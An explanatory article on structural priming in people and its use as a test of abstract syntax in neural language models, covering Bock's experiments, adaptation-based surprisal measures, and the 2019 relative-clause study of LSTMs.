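# Structural Priming as a Test of Abstract Syntax in Neural Language Models

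## What is structural priming, and why is it taken as evidence of abstract syntax?

Structural priming is the tendency of people to reuse a sentence structure they have just encountered, and to process it more easily when they encounter it again. Someone who has just said "a rock star sold an undercover agent some cocaine" is somewhat more likely to describe a picture with "the man is reading the boy a story" than with "the man is reading a story to the boy", even though the two events are unrelated. Psycholinguists have used the effect since the 1980s to infer what sentence structures the mind represents. Since 2018 researchers have run the same kind of experiment on neural language models, and in 2019 one group used it to argue that LSTMs, a type of neural network, organise sentence types into a hierarchy. The strength of that argument depends partly on how well the same reasoning works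 for people, which psychologists still disagree about.

### What a language model outputs

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word (or piece of a word), given the words before it. An LSTM does this by reading one word at a time and carrying a memory state forward. A transformer, the design behind current models, uses a mechanism called attention to draw on all the earlier words. Neither outputs sentence diagrams or labels such as "noun phrase", so researchers have to infer whether a model represents syntax from how its probabilities change or from the numbers inside the network.

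The usual measure is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to a word in its context:

surprisal(word) = −log₂ P(word | preceding words)

Suppose a model has read "The girl handed the" and gives "man" a probability of 1/4 and "brush" a probability of 1/16. The surprisal of "man" is 2 bits and that of "brush" is 4 bits, so the less probable word has the higher surprisal. For a longer stretch the values add up. If the sentence goes on "man a brush", and the three words have probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/8, the surprisals are 2, 1 and 3 bits. Their sum, 6 bits, is the surprisal of the whole sequence, whose probability is 1/64. (Some papers use the natural logarithm, which changes only the unit.)

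Researchers can then measure priming in a system that never describes a picture. If the probability of "man" rises from 1/4 to 1/2 after the model has processed another sentence with the same structure as "handed the man a brush", the surprisal of "man" has dropped by one bit.

### Phrases, word order and gaps

A sentence is a string of words, but most linguists hold that it also has hierarchical syntax, in which words group into phrases and phrases into larger phrases. In "the books that my cousin liked were expensive", the verb "were" is plural because of "books", five words back. The singular noun "cousin" is closer, but it is inside its own phrase and does not affect the verb. A rule based only on neighbouring words would get this wrong.

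The standard test case in priming research is the dative alternation between two English constructions for describing a transfer. The prepositional object form (PO) is "gave the book to the girl", and the double object form (DO) is "gave the girl the book". Nielsen and Christiansen (2023), in *Does he hears a prime I prefer the?*, set out the usual analysis of the PO form as a phrase structure rule, VP → V NP PP, meaning that a verb phrase may consist of a verb ("gave"), a noun phrase ("the book") and a prepositional phrase ("to the girl"). The DO form instead has two noun phrases after the verb, V NP NP.

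These rules apply to phrases of any length, so "gave the book that my cousin liked to the girl" is still V NP PP, even though its string of words is quite different. But the two forms also differ on the surface. One contains "to", and the other puts a word like "a" or "the" directly after a noun ("the girl a book"). Priming is hard to interpret mainly because a reader or a model could use these surface cues without any notion of a phrase.

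Relative clauses are a harder case because part of their structure has no visible words. A relative clause modifies a noun, as "that my cousin liked" does in "the book that my cousin liked". The verb "liked" normally needs an object after it, but here the reader has to understand "the book" as the object. Linguists call the empty position after "liked" a gap. In "the cousin that liked the book", the gap is in the subject position, before "liked". English also allows "the book my cousin liked", which omits "that" but has the same gap at the end. Two relative clauses can therefore share a gap but differ in their visible words, and a system that treats them alike because of the gap has picked up something that no single word marks.

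### Bock's experiment and the inference from it

Kathryn Bock demonstrated the effect in the laboratory in 1986. *The role of explicit memory in syntactic persistence* reports that she disguised the session as a recognition memory test. Participants heard and repeated a sentence, the prime, and then described a picture of an unrelated event that could be expressed with either of two structures. They produced more PO descriptions after PO primes and more DO descriptions after DO primes. The same happened with actives and passives. Hearing a passive made speakers more likely to say "The church is being struck by lightning" instead of "Lightning is striking the church."

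The picture is the same whichever prime precedes it, so any difference in the descriptions must come from the prime. The two versions of the prime report the same sale in nearly the same words, so the relevant difference between them is how the words are arranged. The prime, about selling cocaine to an undercover agent, also shares no content words with the description, about a bedtime story. What carries over must therefore be a property that both sentences have and that does not depend on their particular nouns and verbs, which is why the result is taken as evidence of abstract syntax.

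Branigan and Pickering (2016) base a research programme on this logic in *An experimental approach to linguistic representation*. They propose that priming should end linguists' reliance on speakers' judgments of whether a sentence sounds right (acceptability judgments). They argue from priming results for a single, fairly shallow level of syntax that is separate from meaning and sound but includes some unpronounced elements. If they are right about those elements, priming could reveal gaps as well as pronounced phrases.

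Bock's first experiment shows priming that is more abstract than the content words, but it does not show that the priming comes from phrase structure. A PO prime and a PO description also share the word "to", both mention the thing transferred before the recipient, and they may have a similar rhythm. Any of these similarities could explain the effect.

### Ruling out the rivals

Bock first tested whether priming depends on repeating the preposition. In a 1989 experiment, primes with "for", such as "The secretary is baking a cake for her boss", led speakers to produce descriptions with "to" just as often as primes with "to" did, so the repetition was evidently not necessary.

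Bock and Loebell (1990), in *Framing sentences*, then tried to separate phrase structure from the roles that people and things play in an event. One prime, "The wealthy widow drove an old Mercedes to the church", has the V NP PP structure of a dative, but the church is a destination, not a recipient. It raised the rate of PO descriptions as much as a true dative about giving the car to the church. In a second experiment, they tested whether "The 747 was landing by the airport's control tower" primes passives. On the simple analysis, this sentence has the same phrases in the same order as "The 747 was alerted by the airport's control tower", but the aeroplane is the agent only in the first. Both kinds of prime produced the same number of passive descriptions.

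Their third experiment tested the opposite case, in which sentences resemble each other on the surface but differ in structure. "Susan brought a book to Stella" and "Susan brought a book to study" have the same rhythm and differ only in the last word, but "to Stella" is a prepositional phrase, while the "to" in "to study" introduces a verb. Only the first sentence primed prepositional datives. This is probably the neatest contrast in the early literature, since it counts against both the word "to" and metre as the source of priming. Bock and Loebell concluded that speakers repeat the phrase structure of the prime whatever event it describes.

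### How large the effect is

Mahowald, James and colleagues (2016), in *A meta-analysis of syntactic priming in language production*, pooled the experiments published up to 2013, which came to 343 experimental conditions from 69 papers. They measured each effect as a log odds ratio. If p is the proportion of descriptions that use structure X after an X prime, and q is the proportion after a prime of the alternative structure, then

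log odds ratio = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))

If speakers produce 34% passives after a passive prime and 20% after an active one, the log odds ratio is 0.72. Across the 220 conditions in which prime and target shared no critical words, the average log odds ratio corresponded to an odds ratio of 1.67. An effect of that size would raise the use of a structure from 50% to 63%. This is a modest effect that shows up in averages over many trials but would be too small to notice in a single conversation.

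Priming is stronger when prime and target share a word, particularly the verb, an effect called the lexical boost. Pickering and Branigan first reported it in 1998, in a study where people completed sentence fragments. A prime with "showed" had a larger influence on a target with "showed" than a prime with "gave" did. In the meta-analysis, the average odds ratio with overlap was 3.26, enough to raise the use of a structure from 50% to 77%. The added effect of repeating a word was larger than the effect of structure alone, so a test of a language model that lets words recur may be measuring mostly the boost.

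In a meta-analysis, Mahowald and colleagues found no sign of serious p-hacking in studies that test whether a structure primes, and estimated that these studies had 82% statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. For studies of what makes priming stronger or weaker, the estimate was 53%. The evidence that priming exists is therefore strong, but there is weaker evidence for claims that one kind of prime works as well as another, including Bock and Loebell's key results. The meta-analysis also covers only production. In comprehension, some experiments found priming only when the verb was repeated, while others found it without repetition.

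### Leftover activation or learning

The two dominant accounts of the mechanism behind structural priming are short-term activation and longer-term adaptation. *The Persistence of Structural Priming* (Bock and Griffin, 2000) contrasts the two.

In Pickering and Branigan's version of the activation account, the speaker's mental lexicon has a node for each way of combining phrases, such as "noun phrase plus prepositional phrase" and "noun phrase plus noun phrase". Verbs such as "give" and "show" link to both. *Interactive structure building in sentence production* (Fukumura and Yang, 2024) explains that processing a PO prime leaves some activation on the first node, which makes it slightly easier to select for the next speaker who needs a dative. The prime also activates the link between that node and the prime's verb. When the verb recurs, the leftover activation on the link adds to that on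 the node, producing the lexical boost.

Bock and Griffin found priming across as many as ten intervening sentences, whereas activation should fade within seconds or disappear as other sentences are processed. Franklin Chang, Gary Dell and Kathryn Bock offered an explanation in 2006 with a computational model that learns to produce sentences by predicting each next word and adjusting itself in proportion to its error. The model kept learning as it processed the prime, and the small adjustments it made were enough to shift its later choices. Priming was thus a side effect of the same process by which the model had learned grammar. On this view, people never stop learning their language, and priming is a result of that learning. The account also predicts that a surprising prime should have more effect than an expected one. *Implicit Learning and Syntactic Persistence* (Jaeger and Snider, 2007)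 linked surprisal to repetition in conversation in this way.

The learning account fits reasonably well with evidence that people with amnesia show structural priming even though their memory for the prime sentences is impaired. The lexical boost fades within a few sentences, while priming without shared words persists. Many researchers now suspect that learning causes the lasting effect and that a separate, short-lived memory of the prime's words causes the boost.

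The learning account makes language models natural subjects for priming experiments, since they too acquire whatever grammar they have by predicting the next word and correcting the error. An experimenter can prime a model by training it briefly on the prime, or by keeping its weights fixed and placing the prime earlier in its input.

### Does human priming reflect syntax alone?

Bock and Loebell's experiment with locative primes, such as a sentence about a landing aeroplane, was for decades the best evidence that phrase structure can prime independently of words and meaning. They acknowledged a flaw in it. Every locative prime contained "by" and a form of "be", as did every passive, but the active sentences used for comparison contained neither.

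In *How abstract is syntax?*, Ziegler, Bencini and colleagues (2019) reran the experiment with 300 English speakers, more than twice as many as in any experiment in the 2016 meta-analysis. They also added a fourth type of prime that avoided both words. Participants read each prime aloud and described a picture using a verb the experimenters supplied. Everyone saw active primes and one of the other three types. The priming effect is the percentage of passive descriptions after that type of prime minus the percentage after active primes.

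| Prime | Example | Priming effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Passive | The 747 was radioed by the airport control tower | 7.1 |
| Locative with "by" | The 747 was landing by the airport control tower | 5.9 |
| Locative without "by" | The 747 has landed near the airport control tower | −0.8 |

Locatives with "by" again primed passives about as well as passives themselves did. Locatives without "by" and "be" did not prime them, and the data for these locatives were about 44 times more likely if there was no priming than if there was some. On the usual simple analysis, all three sentence types have the same tree, so sharing a tree cannot be enough to produce priming.

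Null results in this field deserve some suspicion. In *Priming is swell but its far from simple*, Ziegler, Snedeker and Wittenberg (2017) observe that a positive effect always shows that prime and target have something in common, whereas a missing effect constrains theory less because so much varies from task to task. Here the other two conditions produced priming in the same task with the same pictures, which removes most of that worry. But the new prime changed both "by" and the auxiliary verb, and the experiment doesn't show which change mattered. It also doesn't show whether "by" primes on its own or only as the head of a stored "by" phrase. Bock and Loebell's "to study" result makes the second more likely if datives and passives work the same way.

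A deeper difficulty is that linguists disagree about the structure of the passive. Some treat it as a transitive sentence underneath, in which case "was radioed by" and "has landed near" have different trees, and the absence of priming between them is not evidence against abstract syntax. Ziegler and colleagues reply that no theory assigns different trees to locatives just because one has "by" and another has "near". If only the "by" locatives prime passives, the tree cannot be the reason, and Bock and Loebell's finding is no longer evidence for abstract syntactic priming. That argument seems right, though, as Ziegler and colleagues concede, it does not rule out such priming.

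The dative evidence has drawn similar criticism. Ziegler and Snedeker (2018) point out that the sentences about the widow driving to the church and giving to the church were both compared with a double object sentence, which differs from them in syntax and in how it frames the event. Either difference could produce the result. The same concern applies to the "for" primes of 1989, since baking someone a cake implies that the person gets it.

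Other experiments show that the order of roles can prime. "Heap the wagon with straw" and "heap straw onto the wagon" have the same phrases in the same order, V NP PP, yet speakers tend to repeat whichever pattern they last encountered. Mary Hare and Adele Goldberg found in 1999 that "The officers provided the soldiers with guns" primes double object datives. It has the phrase structure of the prepositional form, but the recipients come before the thing they receive, as in a double object sentence. Fukumura and Yang conclude from their experiments that speakers choose the order of roles and the grammatical structure together, each influencing the other, and they reject a syntactic stage isolated from meaning.

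A direct rebuttal of the 2019 experiment is hard to find. The best remaining evidence for purely structural priming comes from two cases that Ziegler and colleagues acknowledge are awkward for their view. In the first, people who have read that burglars "broke the door down" are more likely to say that high prices "scared the customers off" than "scared off the customers". In the second, Dutch speakers repeat the order of auxiliary and participle at the end of a subordinate clause, although the order seems to make no difference to the meaning. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that rhythm may be the cause, but there is little evidence either way. Both cases concern word order, so they show that people store an arrangement of words separately from its meaning, but leave open whether that arrangement is nested.

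Nielsen and Christiansen tested whether a sequence of word classes can prime people even when the words do not form a phrase. They used three-word fragments such as "in a short" and "of the best", which share the sequence preposition, determiner, adjective. Forty students judged whether each fragment could occur in an English sentence, and they were 32 milliseconds faster when the previous fragment had the same sequence of word classes than when it was unrelated. A second experiment with 57 students found an advantage of about the same size, though the evidence for it was weaker. Responses were also 58 milliseconds faster than after fragments with the same word classes in reverse order, so the word classes alone, regardless of order, cannot explain the effect. Nielsen and Christiansen allow that participants may still have been building phrases around the fragments, and judging three words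 is a very different task from describing a picture. They also found that people repeat such sequences in transcribed telephone conversations, after excluding cases that repeated words or whole phrases could explain. If a sequence of word classes can prime people without any grouping into phrases, then priming between two sentences of the same type does not by itself show that the person or model processing them had grouped the words into phrases.

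## How does the adapt-and-test method measure similarity between sentence types?

Priming by weight update, or adaptation, means briefly training an already trained language model on sentences of one structure, then checking how well it predicts new sentences. This fits the learning account of human priming, in which every sentence slightly changes a person's grammar. In *A Neural Model of Adaptation in Reading* (2018), van Schijndel and Linzen applied adaptation to an LSTM to test whether a model that keeps learning as it processes text predicts human reading times better than one that does not. In *Using Priming to Uncover the Organization of Syntactic Representations* (2019), Prasad, van Schijndel and Linzen turned the procedure into a measure of how similar two sentence types are to a model.

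### Updating a model after every sentence

The LSTM of the 2018 study had already learned from 90 million words of English Wikipedia. Van Schijndel and Linzen gave it new texts one sentence at a time. After each sentence they computed how badly the model had predicted the words, and changed all its weights once, in the direction that would have reduced the error. The model then used the new weights to predict the next sentence. If θ stands for the weights and L(s) for the model's average surprisal on sentence s, the change is

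θ(new) = θ − η ∇L(s)

The gradient ∇L(s) measures how much the surprisal would change if each weight changed slightly, and the learning rate η sets the size of the weight update. The model always predicted a sentence before learning from it, so the prediction could not benefit from having already seen that sentence.

The texts came from the Natural Stories corpus, which contains ten narratives with word-by-word reading times from 181 native English speakers. Adaptation cut the model's perplexity on them from 141.5 to 87.0. Perplexity is 2 raised to the average surprisal per word in bits, so this is a drop of about 0.7 bits per word. Adaptation helped more on the seven fairy tales than on the three documentary texts, probably because the model's earlier training on encyclopaedia text had prepared it less well for fairy tales.

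People read surprising words more slowly, so a good model of their expectations should give high surprisal to the words that slow them down. Surprisal from the unadapted model predicted reading times, with a coefficient of 6.64 in a regression that also included word length and sentence position. When van Schijndel and Linzen added surprisal from the adapting model, its coefficient was 8.45. The unadapted model's coefficient fell to −0.89, which was not reliably different from zero, so its surprisal was redundant once the adapting model's was included.

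This improvement need not involve syntax. The same characters and words recur throughout a story, so a model could improve just by raising the probability of recent words. Van Schijndel and Linzen therefore ran two tests on constructed sentences.

Van Schijndel and Linzen took the materials for one experiment from a reading study by Alex Fine and Florian Jaeger. In "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid", "warned" looks like the main verb until the reader reaches "conducted". The sentence is much easier with "who were warned". Van Schijndel and Linzen measured the model's surprisal at "conducted the midnight" in the difficult version and subtracted its surprisal at the same words in the easy one. This difference shrank as the model worked through the materials, while the model's surprisal on the easy sentences hardly changed. Fine and Jaeger had found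 a similar pattern in people, but the comparison carries limited weight because in 2018 Caoimhe Harrington Stack and colleagues reported that they could not replicate an earlier finding of such rapid adaptation by Fine's group.

The other test used the dative alternation. Van Schijndel and Linzen scattered 100 double object (DO) sentences among 1,000 ordinary ones, adapted the model to the whole set and froze its weights. To measure lexical adaptation, they tested it on the prepositional object (PO) versions of the same 100 sentences, which repeat the vocabulary in a different structure. To measure syntactic adaptation, they used 100 new DO sentences that shared no content words with the original 100. At the best learning rate, about 2, perplexity fell by 94% on the sentences with familiar words and by 84% on those with the familiar structure. Adapting to PO sentences instead gave very similar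 results.

The learning rate strongly affected adaptation. A rate of 20, which was used in the model's original training, impaired syntactic adaptation more than lexical adaptation, and a rate of 200 raised perplexity into the billions. Van Schijndel and Linzen suggest that syntactic adaptation is fragile because a model can observe words directly but has to infer structure from several sentences. The size of a priming effect therefore depends partly on the learning rate the experimenter chooses, so effects from different experiments are hard to compare directly.

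The 84% may not be due to the DO structure alone. The new DO sentences were short descriptions of everyday transfers, quite unlike encyclopaedia prose, and a model would probably predict them better after adapting to almost any set of similar sentences. The experiment did not test the model on new PO sentences, which would have shown how much of the gain was specific to the DO structure.

### The drop in surprisal

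The measure of Prasad and colleagues is built around that missing comparison. They recorded a trained model's average surprisal per word on a test set Y, trained the model further on a small set X whose sentences all had the same structure, and recorded the surprisal on Y again. They call the drop A(Y | X), for the adaptation of Y given X:

A(Y | X) = surprisal of Y before adaptation − surprisal of Y after adaptation

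Each adaptation set had 20 sentences and each test set had 50. Adaptation to each new structure X started from the original model, so that training on one structure could not affect the next.

The sentences come from templates, so the same content can appear in several structures. Suppose the adaptation set X contains "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country", in which an object relative clause modifies "conspiracy". A test set with the same structure might contain "The proposal that the receptionist managed shocked the CEO". A word-matched test set without a relative clause would contain "The proposal managed the receptionist and shocked the CEO", where "and" joins two verb phrases (coordination). The two test sentences share their nouns and verbs with each other but not with the adaptation sentence. So if surprisal falls more on the relative clause than on the coordination,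 the nouns and verbs alone are probably not the reason. Most later work with the method depends on this comparison between same-type and different-type test sets.

### Correcting for a surprising start

A sentence type may show a large drop in surprisal simply because the model predicted it badly to begin with, so comparing raw drops can mislead. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel (2020) explain in *Filler-gaps that neural networks fail to generalize* that a model has more room to improve on surprising sentences. The coordination sentence above, for example, may have a high surprisal just because proposals do not manage receptionists.

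A little calculus shows where the problem comes from. For one small update on X, the drop in surprisal on Y is approximately

A(Y | X) ≈ η ∇L(X) · ∇L(Y)

The dot product is large when the two gradients point in similar directions, meaning that the weight changes which help with X also help with Y. This is the kind of similarity the experiment is after. But the dot product also grows with the length of each gradient, and badly predicted sentences usually have long ones. A surprising Y can therefore have a large drop even if its gradient is only loosely aligned with that of X. (Twenty sentences are more than one small update, so the formula is only a rough guide.)

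Prasad and colleagues found that the drop was indeed larger for test sets with higher initial surprisal, and they used linear regression to remove the relationship. They fitted a line that predicts the drop from the initial surprisal:

A(Y | X) = β₀ + β₁ Surp(Y) + ε

Surp(Y) is the surprisal of Y before adaptation, centred on its mean, so a test set of average difficulty has the value zero. The intercept β₀ is the expected drop for such a set. The slope β₁ is the extra drop expected for each extra unit of initial surprisal, and ε is whatever the line does not explain. The adaptation effect is the drop minus the part due to the slope:

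AE(Y | X) = A(Y | X) − β₁ Surp(Y) = β₀ + ε

The slope in their data was 0.061.

In an example with invented numbers, an experimenter adapts a model to object relatives, then tests it on new object relatives and on word-matched coordination. The mean initial surprisal is 7.5 and β₁ is 0.1.

| | Object relatives | Coordination |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal before adaptation | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| Surprisal after adaptation | 7.2 | 6.6 |
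| Raw drop, A | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Initial surprisal minus the mean | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Correction, β₁ times the row above | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Adaptation effect, AE | 0.75 | 0.45 |

The object relatives were harder at the start, so the correction slightly reduces their drop and slightly increases the drop for the coordination sentences. The model still adapted more to the structure it had trained on, but the difference was smaller than in the raw drops.

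### Comparing models with different amounts of training

Prasad and colleagues also wanted to compare models trained on 2, 10 and 20 million words with each other and with models that had no training at all. The AE is a poor tool for this. A model that has learned from more text has firmer expectations, so 20 new sentences should shift them less. They therefore divided the AE for members of a class by the AE for non-members:

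D(X, not X) = AE(X₂ | X₁) / AE(not-X₂ | X₁)

Here X₁ is the adaptation set, X₂ is a new set with the same structure, and not-X₂ is a set without it. A D above 1 means that adaptation helped sentences with the structure more than sentences without it. In the invented example, D is 0.75 / 0.45, or about 1.67. If a second model adapted half as much to everything, its AEs would be 0.375 and 0.225. The difference between them would be half as large, but D would still be about 1.67.

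The same ratio can be computed for broader classes, such as all relative clauses. Prasad and colleagues adapted a model to one type of relative clause, then divided its average AE on the other types by its average AE on coordination. They repeated this for each type and averaged the ratios. Each ratio comes from a single adaptation set, so the learning rate and the magnitude of that set's gradient affect the numerator and denominator alike and should largely cancel.

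The cancelling is exact only if more training scales both AEs by the same factor. Suppose the second model's raw drops halve to 0.4 and 0.2, but its initial surprisals and the slope stay the same. The correction is still 0.05 in each direction, so the AEs are 0.35 and 0.25, and D falls to 1.4 even though the raw drops kept the same proportions. Any general benefit from adaptation has a similar effect. If getting used to short, simple sentences added 0.3 to both of the original AEs, the difference between them would stay at 0.3, but D would again fall to 1.4. A change in D between models is therefore weaker evidence than a difference between AEs within one model, and it makes sense to look at both.

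Centring also matters for D. With the uncentred surprisals of 8.0 and 7.0, the two AEs in the example would be 0 and −0.3. They would still differ by 0.3, but their ratio would be meaningless.

### What a shared drop shows about representation

Prasad and colleagues treat a larger AE as a sign that the model represents two sentence types more similarly. They reason that training on X changes whatever the model uses to process X, and that this affects Y to the extent that the model uses the same things to process Y. This seems sound, but X and Y may share something other than syntax.

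Prasad and colleagues point out that a model adapting to the sentence about the conspiracy could learn that sentences have nine words, that the third word is "that", or that a noun comes before every verb. Any of these would help with the sentence about the receptionist. They tried to make such regularities unreliable by varying whether nouns were singular or plural and by adding optional adjectives and adverbs. But the test sets share function words with the adaptation sets, so a model can still adapt to "that" or "by".

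Learning can transfer between examples because they belong to the same category or merely because they share a string of text, and a comparison with an untrained model helps to tell which. In *Perturbation*, Rozner and Shain (2026) trained transformers on single examples in which, for instance, "taller" became "tall", and measured how far the change spread to other words ending in "-er". In an untrained network, it spread only between words that shared a token, the unit of text that a model processes, regardless of whether "-er" marked a comparison, as in "taller", or a person who does something, as in "teacher". After normal training, it spread mainly between words in which "-er" had the same function.

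Another problem is that every sentence trains the model on many parts of the grammar at once. Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, note that almost any English sentence gives practice in subject-verb agreement. They tried to isolate one phenomenon at a time by taking pairs of sentences that differ in a single respect, one grammatical and one not, and training only on the difference between their gradients. They adapted a transformer to each of 67 sets of such pairs and tested it on all the other sets. Training on one set tended to improve results on other sets for the same grammatical phenomenon, and this grouping predicted transfer better than shared vocabulary did (a correlation of 0.33 against 0.16 in the largest model). These correlations are modest, but they support the idea that transfer follows grammar to some extent.

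In their largest model, transfer between two phenomena correlated more strongly with the alignment of their gradients (0.69) than with the overlap between the weights that learning them would change (0.39). Two sentence types can thus depend on many of the same weights and still not help each other, if learning them changes those weights in different ways. Weber and colleagues found such interference among constructions with gaps, some of which formed groups that helped their own members and harmed the others. A small or negative AE therefore does not prove that a model represents two structures separately.

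Bhattacharya and van Schijndel control for shared words with a baseline. They also adapt the same model to the same sentences with the words of each one shuffled, and count only the adaptation effect beyond what the shuffled sentences produce. This removes the benefit of familiar words but keeps any information in word order, including frequent word pairs, which a model can learn without representing phrases. The baseline is partly a response to Kodner and Gupta (2020), who object in *Overestimation of Syntactic Representation in Neural Language Models* that Prasad and colleagues never set a threshold for a meaningful effect and that models without syntax can pass their test. Bhattacharya and van Schijndel reply that the effects in those models are much smaller, so the method is usable with suitable baselines.

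### The straight line and the average

The regression correction assumes that the drop rises in a straight line with initial surprisal, and that the scatter around the line is about the same throughout. Sinclair, Jumelet and colleagues (2021), in *Structural Persistence in Language Models*, found that neither assumption held in their data. If the drop levels off for very surprising sentences, for example, the line predicts too large a drop for them, so the correction subtracts too much and makes these sentence types look less similar to X than they are. If the scatter is uneven, an AE that would be unusual for one type may be ordinary for another.

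Sinclair and colleagues tested transformers on datives and passives, so their finding does not prove that the correction failed for the LSTMs and relative clauses in the 2019 study. Such a failure would probably matter little for the main same-type comparisons there, in which the AEs differed by 0.2 to 0.5. But the AE on other types of relative clause exceeded the AE on coordination by only about 0.08. With a slope of 0.061, a one-unit difference in initial surprisal changes an AE by nearly that much, so the shape of the regression line could matter for this contrast. Sinclair and colleagues avoid the regression by comparing the probability of the same target after two different primes, and the same comparison would work with two adapted models.

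Averaging surprisal over the whole sentence also hides where it fell. In a ten-word sentence, an average drop of 0.8 bits is a total of 8 bits. Nearly all of that drop may occur at the main verb, which shows that the relative clause has ended without an object, or it may be spread across all the words. Learning about gaps should mostly affect surprisal near the gap, whereas learning that the third word is usually "that" should mostly affect the third word, but both could produce the same average.

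Other experiments measure surprisal only at the words where the structure makes a difference. Van Schijndel and Linzen did so in their 2018 test with "conducted the midnight". Howitt, Nair and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizations across filler-gap dependencies in neural language models*, added sentences like "It is these snacks that Mary bought last week" to an LSTM's training data and measured surprisal just after the verb. A model that has learned the pattern should give "last week" a lower surprisal after "It is these snacks that Mary bought" than after "It is apparent that Mary bought", and should do the reverse for "the cheese". A general improvement in predicting the sentences would not produce both effects. Howitt and colleagues then tested other constructions with gaps and concluded that the model relied on surface properties of its input instead of a generalisation shared by all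 the constructions.

Rozner and Shain apply the same principle to adaptation itself, using a single training example. In one test, they trained a transformer to continue "I know who the man liked" with "him" instead of a full stop, so that "him" filled a position that should be empty. They then checked whether the model had become more likely to fill the gap in other constructions, such as "Who the man liked was". For each construction, they also tested closely matched sentences without a gap and subtracted the change in those from the change in the sentences with one. Early in the model's original training, the error spread about equally to sentences with and without gaps, but later it spread much more to those with gaps.

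## What did the relative-clause experiment find in LSTM models?

In 2019, Prasad and colleagues used relative clauses to test whether LSTMs treat sentences as similar because they share a gap, even when their visible words differ. The adaptation effects grouped the sentences much as a linguist would, but the researchers' control tests undercut the part of the result that depended on the gap.

### Seven sentence types and 75 models

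The experiment used a template for each of seven sentence types, five with a relative clause and two without. Reduced relative clauses leave out "that", and reduced passive relative clauses also leave out "was".

| Sentence type | Example | Gap | Marker words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object relative, unreduced | The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country | object | that |
| Object relative, reduced | The conspiracy the employee welcomed divided the country | object | none |
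| Passive relative, unreduced | The conspiracy that was welcomed by the employee divided the country | subject | that, was, by |
| Passive relative, reduced | The conspiracy welcomed by the employee divided the country | subject | by |
| Active subject relative | The employee that welcomed the conspiracy searched the buildings | subject | that |
| Coordination, matched to object and passive relatives | The conspiracy welcomed the employee and divided the country | none | and |
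| Coordination, matched to subject relatives | The employee welcomed the conspiracy and searched the buildings | none | and |

One coordination type starts with the noun that would normally be the object, which keeps the nouns in the same order as in the object and passive relatives. This makes many of its sentences implausible, such as one in which an equation reviews some physicists.

Every template had slots for a subject, two objects, two verbs and two optional adverbs. Putting one set of words into all seven templates produced seven sentences with almost the same vocabulary. The main verb sometimes had to change, since an employee can search a building but a conspiracy cannot. The templates drew on 223 verbs, 164 nouns, 78 adjectives and 24 adverbs. Prasad and colleagues sorted these words into small classes and specified by hand which classes could combine. For example, a friend or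 cousin could congratulate a scientist.

They also varied the sentences at random. Nouns were plural 40% of the time, half of the noun phrases had an adjective, and 40% of the adjectives had an intensifier such as "very". Adverbs appeared half the time, before or after the verb. As a result, "that" is the third word in only about half of the unreduced object relatives, so a model gains less from learning its position. The variation does not break up short word sequences, though. As Kodner and Gupta point out, unreduced object relatives may often contain "that the", which subject relatives never do.

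Each of the five lists of materials had its own adaptation and test sets for every type, and the two sets shared only function words and intensifiers.

Prasad and colleagues used 75 LSTMs from *Quantity doesn't buy quality syntax with neural language models* (van Schijndel, Mueller and Linzen, 2019), which tested whether bigger networks and more training text improve grammar. Each model had two layers of 100, 200, 400, 800 or 1,600 units and was trained on 2, 10 or 20 million words of Wikipedia. Five models covered each combination, trained on separate portions of the text, which guards against mistaking a quirk of one network or text sample for a general result. Each model adapted to each of the seven sentence types separately, so a single list required 525 adaptations, each followed by tests on all seven types.

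### How the sentence types grouped

For all seven types, a model that had adapted to one type improved more on new sentences of that type than on word-matched sentences of the other types. The table gives the size of this advantage, as the difference between the two adaptation effects in bits of surprisal per word. (The regression coefficients in the paper are half as large, because Prasad and colleagues coded the two conditions as 1 and −1.)

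| Type the models adapted to | Same-type advantage |
|---|---|
| Unreduced object relative | 0.51 |
| Unreduced passive relative | 0.46 |
| Active subject relative | 0.39 |
| Reduced object relative | 0.34 |
| Coordination, matched to subject relatives | 0.29 |
| Coordination, matched to object and passive relatives | 0.29 |
| Reduced passive relative | 0.20 |

These differences are large. Over a ten-word sentence, 0.51 bits per word adds up to about 5 bits, so adaptation raised the probability of a same-type sentence by a factor roughly 35 times larger than for a different-type one. The measure therefore detects some kind of similarity. But the types differ in words and word order as well as structure, and both object and passive relatives showed a larger advantage with "that" than without it, so the visible words probably contributed.

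Adapting the models to one type of coordination improved their predictions for the other type by 0.35 bits per word more than it improved their predictions for relative clauses. Only one of the two types is often nonsensical, so the models were not simply grouping sentences by plausibility. But both types contain "and" and have the same sequence of word classes, so the models could easily have grouped them without representing phrases.

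The evidence about gaps comes from comparing relative clauses of different types. Adapting to one type helped the other four more than it helped coordination, but only by 0.08 bits per word, less than a quarter of the figure for coordination. Over ten words, this difference makes a relative clause about 1.7 times as probable, relative to coordination, as before adaptation. The difference was highly significant, as was every other comparison of this kind, but with thousands of tests even a tiny difference would be significant. Prasad and colleagues initially took the difference as evidence that the models keep track of whether a sentence contains a gap.

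They then looked for finer groupings among the object and passive relatives, which differ in passivity and reduction. After a model has adapted to sentences like "The conspiracy that the employee welcomed divided the country", a test sentence can match them in passivity only ("The proposal the receptionist managed..."), in reduction only ("The proposal that was managed by the receptionist..."), in both or in neither. The models were sensitive to both features. Compared with a match in neither, a match in reduction increased the adaptation effect by 0.09 and a match in passivity by 0.14.

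Matching both features increased the effect by 0.31, more than the sum of the two separate gains (0.23). Each specific type therefore seems to have a distinctive property that the two features do not capture, perhaps a word sequence such as "that the".

Prasad and colleagues think it makes linguistic sense that passivity matters more than reduction, since reduced and unreduced object relatives have more similar syntax trees than an object relative and a passive one. They note that the word strings are also more similar. Turning a reduced object relative into an unreduced one means inserting one word, while turning it into a reduced passive takes three changes. The result would therefore be the same whether the models were sensitive to trees or only to strings.

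### A hierarchy of types is not a parse tree

Prasad and colleagues concluded that the models organise these sentences hierarchically. The individual types are at the bottom, types that share passivity or reduction form larger groups, and all the relative clauses together form a group separate from coordination. (Strictly, passivity and reduction cross each other like the rows and columns of a grid, and neither is nested inside the other.)

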